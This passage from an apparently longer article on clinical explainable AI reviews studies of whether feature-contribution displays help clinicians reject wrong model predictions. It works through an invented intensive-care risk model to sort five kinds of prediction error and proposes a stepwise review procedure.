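Most research on clinical explanations does not test whether they help people catch wrong predictions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues screened 274 papers on healthcare applications for their review, and 84 had no evaluation with users. In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that only a minority involved clinicians in checking the explanations. They propose expert review as the minimum standard, followed by tests of accuracy, time and confidence, and then by studies of actual use. The 31 evaluations that the survey covers typically had fewer than 25 clinicians.

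In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. They found 45, of which 13 measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Most of the 45 studies used images or video, and only two took place in real clinics.

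An improvement in clinicians' average accuracy can hide an increase in the number of wrong predictions they accept. Explanations made wrong advice more harmful in three studies, including two of the five that found an overall improvement. Suppose a model is right for 90 patients and wrong for 10, and explanations raise the share of right predictions that clinicians accept from 70% to 80% and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. Clinicians then accept 72 right predictions instead of 63, and six wrong ones instead of four. Their overall accuracy rises, even though they accept 50% more wrong predictions.

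Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, so explanations do not always lead to over-reliance. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several experiments, not confined to medicine, in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. Showing feature contributions alongside a prediction may therefore not make hospital staff better at rejecting wrong predictions.

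### Five kinds of error

"Wrong prediction" covers several different faults, and a contribution display is useful for only some of them. Take an invented EBM that estimates the risk of an emergency transfer to intensive care, and this patient:

| Part of the score | Patient's value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | | −2.0 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 6.8 | +1.4 |
| Age | 64 | +0.2 |
| Heart rate | 82 | −0.1 |
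| Breathing rate | 16 | −0.3 |
| Total | | −0.8 (31% risk) |

The estimate of 31% could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | What the display shows | What only the record shows | What neither shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong input value | 6.8 and its +1.4 | A repeat test with a result of 4.1 | The true potassium, if nobody repeated the test |
| Misleading curve | The contribution at this patient's value | The care this patient is receiving | Why past patients with this value did better or worse |
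| Relevant fact missing from the model | Nothing | A new drug that affects the heart | Anything that nobody asked about or wrote down |
| Correct signal with too much weight | The size of the contribution | A reason why it should matter less here | The right size |
| Poor calibration | The 31% | Nothing | How often similar patients had the outcome |

A contribution display helps most when an input is wrong. The large potassium bar gives the doctor a reason to look for a repeat test. If the correct value is 4.1, which contributes −0.2, the risk falls to 8%. But the display is good only at drawing attention to false alarms. If the true potassium were 6.8 and someone had typed 4.1, the cell would be nearly white. Reviewers therefore need to check the darkest cells and also look for normal values that don't fit the patient.

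The display shows only one point on each curve, such as "age 38" and a positive number, which makes a misleading curve harder to catch. Most of Kaur and colleagues' participants accepted a spike even when they could see the whole curve. A small copy of the curve beside the cell, with the patient's position marked, would at least show a jump. It would not have helped with asthma, because that term had only two values.

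When the model lacks a relevant fact, a doctor can add it on the log-odds scale. If a finding is three times as common in patients who have the outcome as in those who do not, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3, which adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. For a patient whose risk was 31%, the new risk is 57%. This works only if the model's features do not already carry the same information. Otherwise, the doctor counts it twice. A display should therefore make the full list of the model's inputs available, because a chart of the top few contributions does not show whether an absent fact is missing from the model or just has a small effect.

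Too much weight is probably the hardest fault to see in a single case, because the value is correct and the direction makes sense. A contribution of +1.4 multiplies the odds by about 4. That may be right for most patients but too much for someone on regular dialysis, whose potassium rises before every session. If the model has no interaction term for dialysis and potassium, both kinds of patient get +1.4. The apartment model had the same fault with bathrooms. A doctor who knows about the dialysis can tell that the estimate is too high but not by how much. Only data on other dialysis patients could establish the right contribution. If it were +0.4, the risk would be 14%.

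Reviewing one patient cannot reveal poor calibration, because a 31% risk is compatible with either outcome. If a hospital looks back at 200 patients with predicted risks of about 30%, it should find about 60 transfers, give or take 13, if the model is well calibrated. If it finds 30, the predictions are too high. If the whole model is off by the same amount in log-odds, lowering the intercept by 0.9 corrects it and reduces this patient's risk to about 15%, without changing the colours of the feature cells.

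Wrong predictions may not always look different from correct ones on a map of feature contributions. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* found that when its model was wrong and unsure, no feature dominated the SHAP pattern. A row of pale cells may therefore mark a difficult case. But a mistyped value or a bad curve can produce a dark cell and a confident error. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* also warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may be the same.

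### A procedure for reviewing a prediction

These errors call for different checks, which a hospital could combine as follows. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Read the case and write down a risk estimate before seeing the model's. | Partly, with lay people and with dermatologists |
| 2. Read any automatic warning about unusual values or combinations. | With lay people only |
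| 3. See the model's estimate, then all its contributions with the raw values. | Not in this order |
| 4. Check the largest contributions in both directions, and any value that doesn't fit the patient, against the record. | No |
| 5. Look for relevant facts that the model doesn't use. | No |
| 6. Decide, and note the reason for any departure from the model. | No |
| 7. Regularly compare predictions, decisions and outcomes across many patients. | As a check on models, but not as an aid to reviewers |

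The first step has the doctor look at the patient before the model's arithmetic can distract them, but it offers only limited protection. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, more than 200 dermatologists classified 24 cases, answering once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, the AI has to be right more than 70% of the time for its advice to help overall. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review compared giving the advice before and after the clinician's own judgement.

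A person's first estimate may also become less independent of the model over time. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before showing them the model's prediction. People who had seen the simple model's weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to its predictions, apparently because they had learned the weights. Doctors who use a readable model every day might similarly start to repeat its mistakes in their own first estimates.

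Clinicians who make their own judgement first can also reject the model's recommendations when the two conflict. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which this happened and patients' outcomes did not change. A hospital could use the note in step 6 to check whether its doctors are right when they overrule the model.

For step 3, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. That would reduce distraction, but, as with the pregnancy display, users might not open the explanation when they agree with the model. The radiology-report study suggests that explanations may be useful when the user and the model are both wrong. It seems better to show the contributions automatically, but only after the doctor has recorded an estimate.

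Few wards could carry out steps 4 and 5 for every patient. Most could instead limit them to cases where the doctor's estimate and the model's fall on opposite sides of the threshold for action, plus a random sample of cases where the two agree, which is needed to find mistakes that the doctor and the model share.

The last step, counting outcomes, is necessary because doctors may not notice a faulty model through experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The task was much simpler than clinical work, with a yes-or-no treatment choice and little information about each patient, but learning from real cases is unlikely to be easier.

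A hospital could also test its reviewers directly, using the method in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. The hospital could include such cases in training sessions, along with cases that have mistyped values or missing facts, and count how many of each kind the reviewers catch.
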